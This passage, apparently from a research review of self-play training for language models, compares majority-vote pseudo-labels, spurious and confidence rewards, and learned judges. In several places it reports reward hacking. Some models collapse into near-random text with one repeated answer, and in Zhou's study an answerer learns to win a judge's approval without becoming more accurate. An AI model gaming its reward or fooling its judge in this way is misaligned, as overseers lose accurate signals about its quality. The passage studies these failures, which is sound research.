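The format-only control gives the answerer a reward of 1 for putting its answer in the required format, whether or not the answer is right. It accounts for 3.5 of the 15.7 points gained in multiplication, but 11.3 of the 16 points gained on linear equations. The remaining 4.7 points on linear equations amount to about five questions in a test of 100. Chen and colleagues conclude that self-play produced genuine gains in reasoning. The multiplication results, from a test of 4,096 problems, support that conclusion much better than the linear equation results do.

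Each trained model's score is the best test accuracy it reached in 100 training steps, averaged over three runs. Selecting the best step by test accuracy somewhat inflates all these scores, including the format-only control's.

One printed example shows how a shared mistake could arise. The asker wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which equals about 235.69. The answerer calculated the division as 3.69, kept only the 3 and replied 235. If most attempts also dropped the fraction, 235 would become the answer key, and an attempt that kept the fraction would score 0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct a mistake the model makes consistently.

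### Pseudo-labels in R-Zero

*R-Zero*, by Huang and colleagues, also appeared at ICLR in 2026. It alternates between training two copies of a model, an asker and an answerer. First the asker trains while the answerer stays fixed. The asker then writes 8,000 questions, the answerer attempts each one ten times, and a program applies the filter and records the most common answer to each one. Finally, the answerer trains on the remaining questions, using those answers as the key, and the cycle repeats.

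Three rounds raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.58 to 49.07, a gain of 6.49 points, of which 5.48 came in the first round. GSM8K and Minerva account for about 4.9 points of the total gain, while the score on the 2025 AIME fell from 6.15 to 4.27. The 8B model gained 5.51 points, but the two OctoThinker models, which are based on Llama, gained only 2.68 and 2.11.

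To find out how often the vote was right, Huang and colleagues compared the pseudo-labels for 200 questions from each round with GPT-4o's answers, which they assumed were correct. They later repeated the check with Google's Gemini and 500 questions. They also tested a version in which one model played both roles, as in Absolute Zero.

| Round | Maths average | Labels GPT-4o confirmed | Labels Gemini confirmed | Maths average, one model | Labels confirmed, one model |
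|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.07 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | not reported | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

The percentages measure agreement with another model rather than with an answer key. GPT-4o may get a hard question wrong, and it may make the same mistake as the smaller model. The two checks differ by 8 to 14 points, so the exact accuracy is uncertain, but both show a drop too steep to be due to chance. One cause of the drop is the asker's reward, which favours questions on which the answerer's attempts disagree. As the questions get harder, the most common answer is less likely to be right.

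The 4B model kept improving through the third round, although more than half of the labels were wrong by then, according to Gemini. A 0.6B model began to decline after the first round, when Gemini confirmed 70.6% of its labels. Huang and colleagues therefore doubt that wrong labels alone cause the decline. When one model played both roles, its labels were worse in every round and its score fell from the second round on. The researchers suspect that a model becomes overconfident when it answers questions it wrote.

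### How long the gains last

Self-play changes the questions and the answerer together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of voting. Shafayat and colleagues kept the questions fixed by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on existing mathematics problems. The model attempted each problem 32 times, and its most common answer served as the answer key. At first, accuracy on new problems rose about as fast as it did when training used the true answers, and it peaked at roughly double the untrained model's accuracy.

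On DAPO's collection of 17,398 competition problems, performance peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of the final performance reached by training with true answers. Accuracy then collapsed while the reward jumped, because the model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. This maximizes an agreement reward, since attempts that all give the same answer always agree.

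Stopping early would have preserved the gains, but identifying when to stop still requires a small answer key. A labelled sample of 1% of the problems was enough. Shafayat and colleagues also stabilised training by using fixed labels based only on the original model's votes, or by using only the easiest third of the problems.

Another family of rewards dispenses with counting. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a confidence reward is higher when the model puts most of the probability on a few options. The reward can therefore be calculated from a single attempt. He and colleagues compared voting with four confidence rewards on a small Qwen3 model. All five eventually failed, in different ways:

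- Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers. If every word has a probability of 0.9, ten words together have a probability of 0.35, but a hundred words have 0.00003.
- Two rewards for low uncertainty, averaged over the words, led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.
- Voting and "self-certainty", which measures how far the probabilities are from being equal for all words, declined more slowly.

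He and colleagues tuned the settings and combined the most stable ones, but training with the vote still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The amount of data mattered more. In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. They conclude that such rewards are useful for adapting a model to a small set of problems, such as the 40 in one competition, but don't scale to large sets. This is a serious limitation for self-play, because the asker is supposed to keep supplying new questions.

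How long voting gives correct rewards also depends on the starting model. On the DAPO problems, almost all the rewards from voting were wrong by step 40 for a base Llama-3.1-8B model and by step 200 for a base Qwen2.5-1.5B model. For a Qwen model of the same size already trained on a stronger model's reasoning, more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct. Among seven models, those whose rewards stayed correct for longer under voting also gained more from training with true answers.

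### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shafayat and colleagues ran all their experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model whose MATH-500 score rose even with random rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in *Spurious Rewards*, where they trained the model on the same problems with different rewards. The table gives each reward's improvement over the untrained model's score of 49.4.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
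|---|---|
| Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 1/2 | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For the third row, Shao and colleagues selected problems on which the vote was wrong and rewarded only attempts that repeated the wrong answer. Every question was therefore like the one with the lost minus sign, yet the score still rose by 24.1 points. Voting raised it by 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than rewarding answers at random. Without the other rows, voting's gain would look like strong evidence that agreement can replace an answer key.

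The model's habit of reasoning in code may explain part of this. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python, which it couldn't run, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training, that share rose to about 90% or more, even with random or wrong rewards. On the newer 2025 AIME, rewards not based on the true answer changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

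The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how much one update can change the model and can favour what the model already tends to do. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training makes Qwen2.5 retrieve memorised answers. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the technical report from Qwen2.5's developers acknowledges possible contamination because the training and validation problems in MATH are so similar. *Checking the Checkers* lists a third explanation, that the gains depend on the model's strength and the clipping effect is too small to matter.

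Shao and colleagues found that random and wrong rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports an OLMo-2 model whose accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when it was trained with coin-toss rewards. Its training inputs were an instruction to solve a maths problem followed by random tokens (words and fragments of words), with no actual problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern. Testing on a second family of models is therefore useful, but it can't rule out gains of this kind.

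A claim that agreement works as a reward needs several controls. Researchers should repeat the same training with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, use models from more than one family, and include test problems written after the models were trained. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt, a comparison that requires no extra training. Chen and colleagues included the format control but report no run with random rewards. Huang and colleagues tested models derived from Llama, but their main comparisons change the asker and the choice of questions, not the answerer's reward.

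### Does voting add knowledge?

A vote can only select an answer that the model has already produced, so it can't add a fact or method missing from every attempt. To see what this means for individual problems, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on 25 of them, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model only became surer of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

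Training a model on wrong answers can still improve its performance on other problems. He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems for which almost every vote was wrong, and its scores on two other sets of competition problems rose. Looking at one question at a time must therefore miss some of the effect of training.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation for why training on voted answers can work even when some of them are wrong. Each update combines the changes from a whole batch of questions. In the batches they measured, a question's own attempts accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If each wrong label pushes the model in a different direction, the errors largely cancel, while changes shared by many questions add up. On five models, the average update from voting pointed in the same direction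 as the average update from true answers, within the margin of error.

Whether errors cancel out depends on whether they are random or systematic. Wilson and colleagues measured the similarity of direction on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The similarity stayed at 1 when they reversed about 20% of the true marks at random, but fell to 0.29 when they reversed the same share by length, rejecting the longest correct attempts and accepting the shortest incorrect ones. When they reversed 31% by length, it was −0.13. A common misconception would be a systematic error, and so would the collapsed model's habit of giving one answer to every question.

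They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps, once with votes and once with true answers. The figures are gains in percentage points on MATH-500.

| Reward | One attempt | Most common of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 23.7 | 2.6 |
| True answers | 26.2 | 9.9 |

Training with votes made single attempts almost as accurate as training with true answers did, but barely improved the accuracy of the most common answer. The model had mostly learned to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting over many. This saves a great deal of computing, but little of the gain came from problems the model couldn't already solve by voting.

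However, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems before training with votes, and it was correct on 13 of those 66 afterwards. That is about three times as many as would change by chance in a fresh set of attempts. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from practice on others.

Wilson and colleagues trained for only twenty steps, while Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse after several hundred. Wilson and colleagues say their result doesn't guarantee that long runs will end the same way. They also used an existing collection of varied problems, whereas a trained asker may write many questions that provoke the same mistake, and those errors would add up.

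### Answers that can't be counted

Voting requires a program that can find the final answer in each attempt and decide whether two answers are the same. Huang and colleagues limit R-Zero to mathematics partly for this reason. Even in mathematics, some attempts contain no readable answer. Shafayat and colleagues leave these out of the vote and discard the question if no attempts remain.

If a model wrote eight essays on the fall of the Roman Republic, each would be different and get one vote, so counting votes couldn't identify the best one. One could instead count the main cause each essay gives, but an essay's quality also depends on its argument and evidence.

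A more flexible method, which He and colleagues include in their survey, groups answers by meaning and rewards each attempt according to the fraction of all attempts that fall in its group. Suppose a model writes eight essays, giving the main cause as armies loyal to their generals in six, the ruin of small farmers in one, and the institutions of a city-state in one. The first six each receive 0.75 and the other two each receive 0.125. A careful defence of a less common view therefore scores lower than a careless essay on the armies, even one with invented evidence.

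Scoring by agreement also requires sorting the essays into groups. An essay that blames both the armies and the ruin of the farmers could go in either group or in one of its own, and its reward could range from 0.125 to 0.75 depending on that choice. A language model can sort the essays, but it is then judging them. The answerer could also learn to write essays vague enough to fit into the largest group.

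## Can a language model judge answers that have no key?

Sorting essays by the main cause they give already takes a language model that can read them, so a designer may as well have that model grade them too. A judge will give a grade to any answer to "Why did the Roman Republic fall?", even without a key. It is harder to make the grade reflect the answer's quality, and to keep it accurate as the answerer improves.

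Judges come in four main forms:

- A trained reward model outputs a single number. It has learned from many pairs of answers, each with a label for the better one.
- A prompted judge is an ordinary language model with written instructions, such as a request for a grade from 1 to 10. It writes the grade as text, often after some reasoning.
- A rubric breaks the grade into criteria for one question. For the Roman question, a criterion might be "explains why soldiers became loyal to their generals", and the judge decides whether the answer meets it.
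- In a comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one, as in AlpacaEval.

Reward models and rubrics differ in how often answers tie. A reward model almost never gives two essays exactly the same score. A rubric with four equally weighted criteria allows only five scores, so a whole group of essays can easily tie, in which case the model being trained learns nothing from them.

A model can also grade its own answers during training, an idea that goes back to *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). The model writes several answers to a prompt and grades them, and training then favours the highest-graded answer over the lowest-graded one. Chu and colleagues warn that self-grading can reinforce the judge's biases. If the model overrates confident essays, for example, it will learn to write confident essays and go on overrating them.

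### A reward model as a fixed judge

The simplest way to use a judge in self-play is to put a reward model where the answer key would be. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, did this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which played both roles. The asker wrote several questions, the answerer attempted each one several times, and the reward model scored every attempt. If V is the average score for one question, then

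- the advantage of an answer is its score minus V;
- the advantage of a question is the average of V over all the questions, minus V for this one.

This version too can reward meaningless questions, because it is zero-sum and the asker gains exactly when the answerer's scores fall. A penalty for moving far from the original model was supposed to keep the questions meaningful, but some runs still ended in nonsense. With an older reward model from OpenAssistant, the answerer often learned to reply to most questions in Python, even those unrelated to programming.

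Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score for the whole exchange. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the question and the answer and gives one point for each of seven criteria the exchange meets. Two require the question to contain a recognisable task and a clear, specific instruction. The other five require the answer to be understandable, relevant, comprehensive, well organised and in a style the user will like. Both players receive the score, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

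Suppose a hard but sensible question gets an average of 2 from the reward model and 6 for quality, while a meaningless one gets 0 and 1. In the zero-sum version, the asker earns −2 for the sensible question and 0 for the meaningless one, so it learns to write nonsense. With the quality score added, it earns 4 for the sensible question and 1 for the meaningless one, so it learns to prefer sensible questions.

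None of the seven criteria mentions truth. After 1,000 training steps, the asker requested instructions for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. The answerer's design was well organised, but it gave the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times that at sea level, when it is about 11 times.

For the final test, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers on AlpacaEval with those of the original model. Ties didn't count as wins, and the original model would win only a third of comparisons with itself, so a win rate of 40% is an improvement.

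| Training | Win rate from the original model | Win rate after earlier training on human-written data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the Alpaca data set | 40.9 | (starting point) |
| Self-play, zero-sum | 40.1 | 40.0 |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6 | 43.1 |

The table supports the claim that self-play can add something after ordinary training, but not the broader claim in the paper's abstract that self-play is more effective than training on data. In the first column, self-play is slightly less effective, although the difference of 0.3 points comes to two or three of AlpacaEval's 805 questions. Much of the gain after ordinary training came from Vicuna, a set of 80 conversational questions, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. Results got worse on Koala, a set of typical chatbot requests. Kuba and colleagues think the asker's questions had become too orderly to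 resemble such requests.

The choice of reward model mattered more than these differences. With the OpenAssistant model, rewards rose during training but AlpacaEval scores didn't. Both rose with Skywork-Reward-V2, the newer model used for all the results above. Kuba and colleagues conclude that when a question has no checkable answer, the reward model's quality limits how far the answerer can improve.

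### One model that asks, answers and judges

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct model to ask, answer and judge, without a separate reward model. Every training step updates the model for all three roles at once.

The judge grades each answer from 1 to 10. Any factual, logical or calculation error limits the grade to 3, and only a flawless answer can get 8 or more. The judge grades the questions too, with 1 to 3 for those that are unsolvable or contradict themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rewards are

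- for the answerer, the average of its grade and a score for correct formatting;
- for the asker, the average of the question's grade, its difficulty (1 minus the answerer's average grade) and a formatting score.

Grading questions only partly removes the asker's incentive to write impossible ones. Suppose an unsolvable question gets a grade of 0.2 and its answers average 0.1. With correct formatting, the asker earns (0.2 + 0.9 + 1)/3, or 0.70. A clear but easy question with a grade of 0.9, whose answers also average 0.9, earns 0.67. A filter therefore keeps questions with a grade below 0.7 out of the answerer's training pool.

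The judge's own reward depends only on formatting. It is 1 for printing exactly one readable score, 0.5 for several and 0 for none. Nothing in training rewards the judge for better judgment, although its judgment may still change as the model learns its other two roles.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on 22 benchmarks. They started some runs with 967 questions, without answers, from existing training sets, and about half the time they gave the asker one of the collected questions as an example.

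| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.33 |
| Absolute Zero | 57.72 |
| Three roles, starting from 16 questions the model wrote | 58.51 |
| Fine-tuning on the 967 questions and their answers | 53.87 |
| Three roles, starting from the 967 questions | 59.87 |
| The same, without training the answerer | 57.79 |
| The same, without training the judge | 57.24 |
| The same, without the question filter | 56.15 |

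The 4.54-point improvement reported in the paper's abstract comes from the version with 967 human-written questions. With only 16 model-written questions, the gain is 3.18 points, and the lead over Absolute Zero is 0.79 points.

The lower rows give reason to doubt how much the judge's grades contributed. When the answerer wasn't trained, the score still rose by 2.46 points, more than half of the full gain. In that run, the grades for answers could affect the model only through the asker's difficulty reward. Some of the improvement may come from learning to put answers between the tags used to find them in the final test. Format probably also explains why training the judge helped, because the program often had to replace unreadable grades with a neutral value.

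All 22 benchmarks have known answers. For most of them, a strong language model checked whether the trained model's answer matched the known one, while programming answers were checked by running the code. The experiment supports using a judge for questions that somebody could have written a key for, but it doesn't test questions like the one about Rome. One observation suggests that such questions may cause difficulty. With poorly chosen prompts and settings, the asker could end up producing only open-ended writing tasks, and the model then did worse on most benchmarks.

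### Rubrics from a hidden document

Judging is easier when the judge has more information than the answerer. In *SCOPE*, the asker starts from a Wikipedia article, searches for related ones and writes a task, which may be a long-form question, a summary, a plan or a piece of writing. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, uses the same documents to write a rubric with at least three criteria. The answerer gets only the task and has to search for the information it needs.

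Suppose the article is about the late Roman Republic and the task is to explain the Republic's fall. The rubric might require the essay to

1. say that Marius recruited men without property;
2. explain that these soldiers relied on their generals for land;
3. mention the killing of Tiberius Gracchus;
4. date the crossing of the Rubicon to 49 BC.

An essay that meets the first three criteria scores 0.75. The judge no longer has to compare whole essays, only to find particular points in the text. But an essay that argues well for a cause missing from the documents gets no credit for that argument, and a list of the four facts with no argument would score very well.

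The asker's difficulty reward has the same shape as R-Zero's and peaks when the average rubric score is 0.5. This works less well for rubric scores than for right-or-wrong marks, because rubric scores can average 0.5 without differing. With the rubric above, eight essays that each meet two criteria all score 0.5. The asker then earns the full difficulty reward, but the identical scores give GRPO no training signal. The paper justifies the reward with a theorem that scores with mean m have variance of at most m(1 − m). This upper limit allows a wide spread when the mean is near one half but doesn't guarantee one.

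The answerer earns its rubric score, multiplied by a factor that falls for answers longer than 1,024 tokens, plus smaller rewards for formatting and searching. The researchers compared this system with ordinary GRPO training on about 9,000 curated prompts, whose rubrics came from more capable models. The same frozen judge graded the answers for both. The table gives average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks, which gpt-5.4-mini graded.

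| Starting model | Before training | Curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

Self-play gained up to 10.4 points, roughly matching training on the curated prompts. Both methods also taught the models how to search over several turns, so the comparison between them is more informative than the gain over the untrained model. Average scores across seven benchmarks of short factual questions with known answers rose by 7.8 to 13.8 points, though the models had trained only on open-ended tasks. The models must therefore have learned more than how to get high scores from a judge.

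Progress slowed when the asker stopped learning. After the first of three rounds, the researchers froze the Qwen3 model's asker and kept training the answerer on its new questions. The score rose by only 0.8 points over the next two rounds, compared with 3.4 when the asker kept training. By the third round, the average rubric score had reached 0.71 on the frozen asker's tasks but stayed near 0.5 on the trained asker's tasks.

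The researchers also varied the size of the judge, changing the model that writes the rubrics and the grader that applies them separately. Answerers trained with graders from 4B to 32B scored within 0.7 points of each other. Replacing the 8B rubric writer with a 4B one lowered the average by 2.8 points, while a 32B writer raised it by only 0.5. The 4B model's rubrics often left out the facts in the document, so any essay on the right topic could satisfy them. These comparisons cover only one round of the answerer's training, but they suggest that a small model can apply a specific rubric well enough even if it can't write one.

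### A judge for actors

Role-playing has no answer key either, since a character can respond well to the same remark in many ways. *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an actor, which answers in character, and a rewriter, which edits the character's description and the conversation so far to make the role harder to play. Both start from the same model, but a much larger fixed model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judges the performances.

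The actor's reward is the judge's grade, reduced for long replies. The actor attempts the original scene and the rewritten scene three times each, and the rewriter's reward is the actor's average grade on the original minus its average on the rewritten version. If the averages are 4.0 and 3.2, the rewriter gets 0.8. If the rewritten scene is more than 50% longer than the original, the rewriter gets −5. The rewriter's reward can't distinguish a demanding character from a contradictory one, because either may lower the actor's grade.

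The game needs existing scenes to start from. Zhang and colleagues used 17,762 English scenes and, in a separate experiment, 2,000 Chinese ones. The rewriter always works from these originals, so its scenes don't drift further from them with each round.

On the Chinese benchmark CharacterEval, a reward model called BaichuanCharRM graded the actors from 1 to 5.

| Qwen2.5-7B actor | Overall grade |
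|---|---|
| No training | 3.25 |
| Training without a rewriter | 3.27 |
| Training with a frozen rewriter | 3.37 |
| Training with a trained rewriter | 3.43 |

The strongest of three competing methods reached 3.36. On the English benchmark, CoSER, GPT-4o graded whole conversations out of 100. The average rose from 51.4 to 59.1, compared with 56.9 for the best competitor. Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark in five languages, graded by Kimi-K2.6. Their actor had the best average in each language, but its lead in Thai was only 0.03 on a ten-point scale.

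Training on this judge's grades barely helped without new scenes. With new scenes, the 7B actor scored higher than the 3.37 that the 72B judge earned when it played the parts itself. A model trained on a judge's grades can therefore outperform the judge at the same task.

### Training the judge as well

A fixed judge can still stop being useful once the answerer's essays are too good for it to tell apart, because their grades will then differ only by noise. J-Zero, from Chu and colleagues, addresses this by training the judge along with the asker and answerer. In each round, the asker trains for 5 steps, the answerer for 15 and the judge for 8.

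The judge can't learn from its own grades, since these would only confirm its existing preferences. Chu and colleagues instead use pairs of answers and rank the two answers in each pair by how they were made.

One of the asker's requests was for a one-week Paris itinerary for a family from New York with children aged 8 and 10. In the first type of pair, the answerer writes one itinerary and the asker writes the other, responding to its own request. The answerer's is labelled as better, because training has rewarded the answerer for good answers and the asker only for difficult questions.

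For the second type, the asker splits the request into subtasks, which here were transport, hotels, daily activities, restaurants and the layout of the document. The answerer completes each one, and the asker combines the results into one itinerary. The label marks this itinerary as better than one the answerer wrote in a single attempt. The reasoning is that a model handles several small tasks more reliably than one large task.

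The judge, a reward model, then learns from these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss, a standard formula for learning from comparisons. If J₊ is its score for the answer labelled better and J₋ its score for the other, the loss is

loss = −log σ(J₊ − J₋), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The value of σ is the probability, according to the judge's scores, that the label is right. Suppose the judge gives the assembled itinerary 3 and the single attempt 1. Then σ(2) is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are reversed, σ(−2) is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is proportional to 1 − σ, so it is about seven times as large in the second case. Pairs on which the judge disagrees with the label therefore have the most influence on training. This is useful if the label is right, but if the label is wrong, it trains the judge to make a mistake.

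### When is the assembled answer worse?

The labels depend on two assumptions, and Chu and colleagues tested both by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in every training pair. They showed it each pair in both orders and dropped ties. The answerer beat the asker in 87.9% of comparisons at first and in about 66% later. The assembled answer won only 21.1% of its comparisons in the first round, first won more than half in the fourth, and later won 70% to 80%.

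The judge trained on equal numbers of both types from the start. If Opus's judgments were right, only about 54% of the labels in the first round were correct, barely better than chance. Chu and colleagues argue that the two types complement each other because the first is reliable early and the second later. They report no run that left out the assembled answers until the fourth round, which would seem simpler.

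They attribute the early failures to the answerer's weakness, since splitting a task helps only if the model can solve the parts. A better answerer may not fix the method's other weak points. For example, another request was for a coffee shop's marketing plan, where the first subtask was to define what made the shop distinctive and the third was to set prices that reflected it. The answerer receives only the original request and the current subtask, not its earlier answers, so it may set luxury prices for a café it has already described as cheap.

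The asker is supposed to resolve such contradictions when it combines the parts. But its training doesn't reward it for writing answers, and the first type of pair relies on its answers being worse than the answerer's. Yet the second type relies on the asker to write the better answer in the pair.

Splitting some tasks also makes the answers worse. For a sketch of a mysterious eighteenth-century aristocrat, the asker made tone and style the fifth subtask, separate from appearance, personality and backstory, though tone and style should come through in those parts. An essay on the fall of the Roman Republic could have the same problem if separate subtasks covered the armies, the farmers and the institutions, but none covered the argument connecting them. A judge trained on such pairs could come to prefer complete lists to good explanations.

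On RM-Bench, a separate test of how well reward models rank answers, the judge's average accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95% over the ten rounds. The largest gain, from 85.08% to 89.85%, was on pairs in which the better answer had the plainer style, which suggests that the judge had not just learned to favour elaborate answers.

### Hints instead of a judge

*G-Zero* (2026) also ranks answers by how they were made, but it has no judge. The asker writes a question and a hint. The answerer responds once with the hint and once without it, and training makes the hinted response more likely and the other less likely. The system uses a score called Hint-δ to reward the asker for challenging questions with informative hints, and to select suitable pairs of responses.

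For the Roman question, a hint might suggest comparing what soldiers could expect from the state and from their generals. The answerer would then learn to make that comparison without the hint, but it would learn to blame an imaginary famine if the hint pointed to one instead.

The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), updates the answerer directly on each preference. J-Zero instead uses its preferences to train a judge, which then grades many new answers. A single wrong label probably does less harm in J-Zero, because the judge combines it with thousands of others and with what it learned earlier, though consistently wrong labels would still mislead the judge.

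### How much the learning judge adds

Chu and colleagues compared the systems on 11 benchmarks with checkable answers and 3 open-ended ones. Qwen3.6-27B graded most of the open-ended answers, and gemma-4-31B-it graded the creative writing.

| Training | 4B model, checkable | 4B model, open-ended | 8B model, checkable | 8B model, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.91 | 9.58 | 50.67 | 13.23 |
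| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 | 53.07 | 15.31 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 | 54.99 | 15.54 |
| J-Zero, fixed judge | 52.72 | 16.37 | not reported | not reported |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 | 58.55 | 23.41 |

Averaged over the two models, J-Zero leads R-Zero by 4.2 points on the checkable benchmarks and by 8.0 on the open-ended ones. R-Zero is a weak baseline for open-ended tasks because it trains on mathematics. A better comparison is the run with a fixed judge, which finished 1.66 points below the full system on checkable benchmarks and 4.44 points below it on open-ended ones. Therefore, about half of J-Zero's open-ended lead over R-Zero for the 4B model (3.71 of 8.15 points) came from having a reward model at all, and the rest came from training it.

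At both model sizes, two thirds of the open-ended gain over the untrained model comes from AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, the 4B model won fewer than 5% of its comparisons even after training. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as both players, J-Zero's open-ended average rose only from 16.97 to 17.32, so the large gains may depend on starting with a base model.

The 4B model improved in each of ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. With a fixed judge, its scores rose about as fast for three rounds and then levelled off. Chu and colleagues conclude that the answerer had reached the limit of what that judge could distinguish.

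Other results complicate this explanation. Training with a fixed 3B judge led to an open-ended score of 19.58, compared with 16.37 with a fixed 8B judge from the same family. If the judge's ability set the limit, the larger judge should normally have done better. The plateau might instead mean that the answerer had learned what one particular judge scores highly, and that retraining the judge helped by changing what it rewards. Training with a fixed judge also doesn't always plateau after three rounds. *SCOPE* reports gains in all six of its rounds, although they shrank from 2.0 points in the first to 0.4 in the last. Its judge writes each rubric from new documents, which may let it draw distinctions that a reward model can't.

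### Where the human preferences enter

J-Zero needs no new human judgments during self-play, but it relies on earlier ones, even though its full title includes the words "from Zero Data". The asker writes all the questions, and no person labels the judge's training pairs. But the judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that had already learned which answers to prefer. The paper that introduced that model (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Scaling Preference Data Curation via Human-AI Synergy", so people helped prepare the preferences it learned from.

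The judge may rely heavily on Skywork's existing preferences in the early rounds. A judge without earlier training would have had to learn from labels that Opus confirmed only about 54% of the time. Skywork's preferences probably kept the grades useful until the assembled answers improved. Starting the judge from the same base model as the players could test this. Chu and colleagues mention such a judge as future work, but in all their reported runs the judge starts from a Skywork model.

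The other systems also depend indirectly on human data. Kuba and colleagues used a smaller Skywork model. The judges in *Multi-Agent Evolve* and *SCOPE* are copies of models that had already learned from human-curated data, as had the 72B model that judged the role-playing actors. Models also graded the open-ended answers in all the final tests, whereas people ranked the stories from SpyRL. If the judges and the final graders share a bias that people don't have, these scores could rise without the answers becoming more useful to readers.

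## Do the players learn to fool the judge, and what prevents it?

A judge's grades can rise because the answers improve or because the answerer learns what the judge accepts. On open-ended questions, it is hard to tell which has happened. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, therefore tested judges on school mathematics, where every question has a known answer, and hid those answers from both the model and the judge. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its models have at most 14 billion parameters.

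### An answer key that training never uses

The questions came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. A Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each question and graded them itself from 0 to 1, accepting those that scored 0.5 or more. DPO then trained the model to favor accepted answers over rejected answers to the same question. Each round used 128 questions, and most runs had two rounds. No model played the asker, so this is only half of the game, but the answerer's reward works the same way as in the full game.

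To keep accuracy low and give the judge many wrong answers to catch, Zhou switched off the model's usual reasoning and asked for a short reply containing only a final answer and a trace of the working. A program measured true accuracy on 1,319 test questions by comparing the final answers with the known ones. The judge was not given this comparison, and training did not use it.

Over three runs with the 4B model, the judge's pass rate rose on average from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. The answers themselves had changed, since on a subset of 128 questions the original, untrained judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before, so the model had not simply learned to write more.

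When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted, and kept everything else the same, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. The judge's reward, not DPO, therefore caused the inflated pass rate.

### Calculating the gap

A judge can make two kinds of error. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its false-negative rate, n, is the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the answerer's accuracy is a, then

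judge's pass rate = a(1 − n) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a gives the amount by which the judge overstates accuracy:

gap = (1 − a)f − an

Before training, the share of correct answers (a) was 0.209, and the judge accepted 0.651 of the wrong answers (f) and rejected 0.036 of the correct ones (n). Out of 1,000 answers, it would accept about 201 of the 209 correct ones and 515 of the 791 wrong ones, or 716 in all. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy was therefore 0.507. After training, f was 0.906 and n was 0.035 in the mildest of the three runs, which gives a gap of about 0.72. The gap averaged 0.735 over the three runs, about 0.23 more than before training.

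Since f can't exceed 1 and n can't fall below 0, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. This bound holds for any judge, because no pass rate can be higher than 1, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. Only the version that uses accuracy from before training could fail, and only if training made the answerer worse. The measurements are more informative than the bound because they show how close the gap comes to it.

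| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, short replies | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B model, short replies | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B model, written reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B model, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

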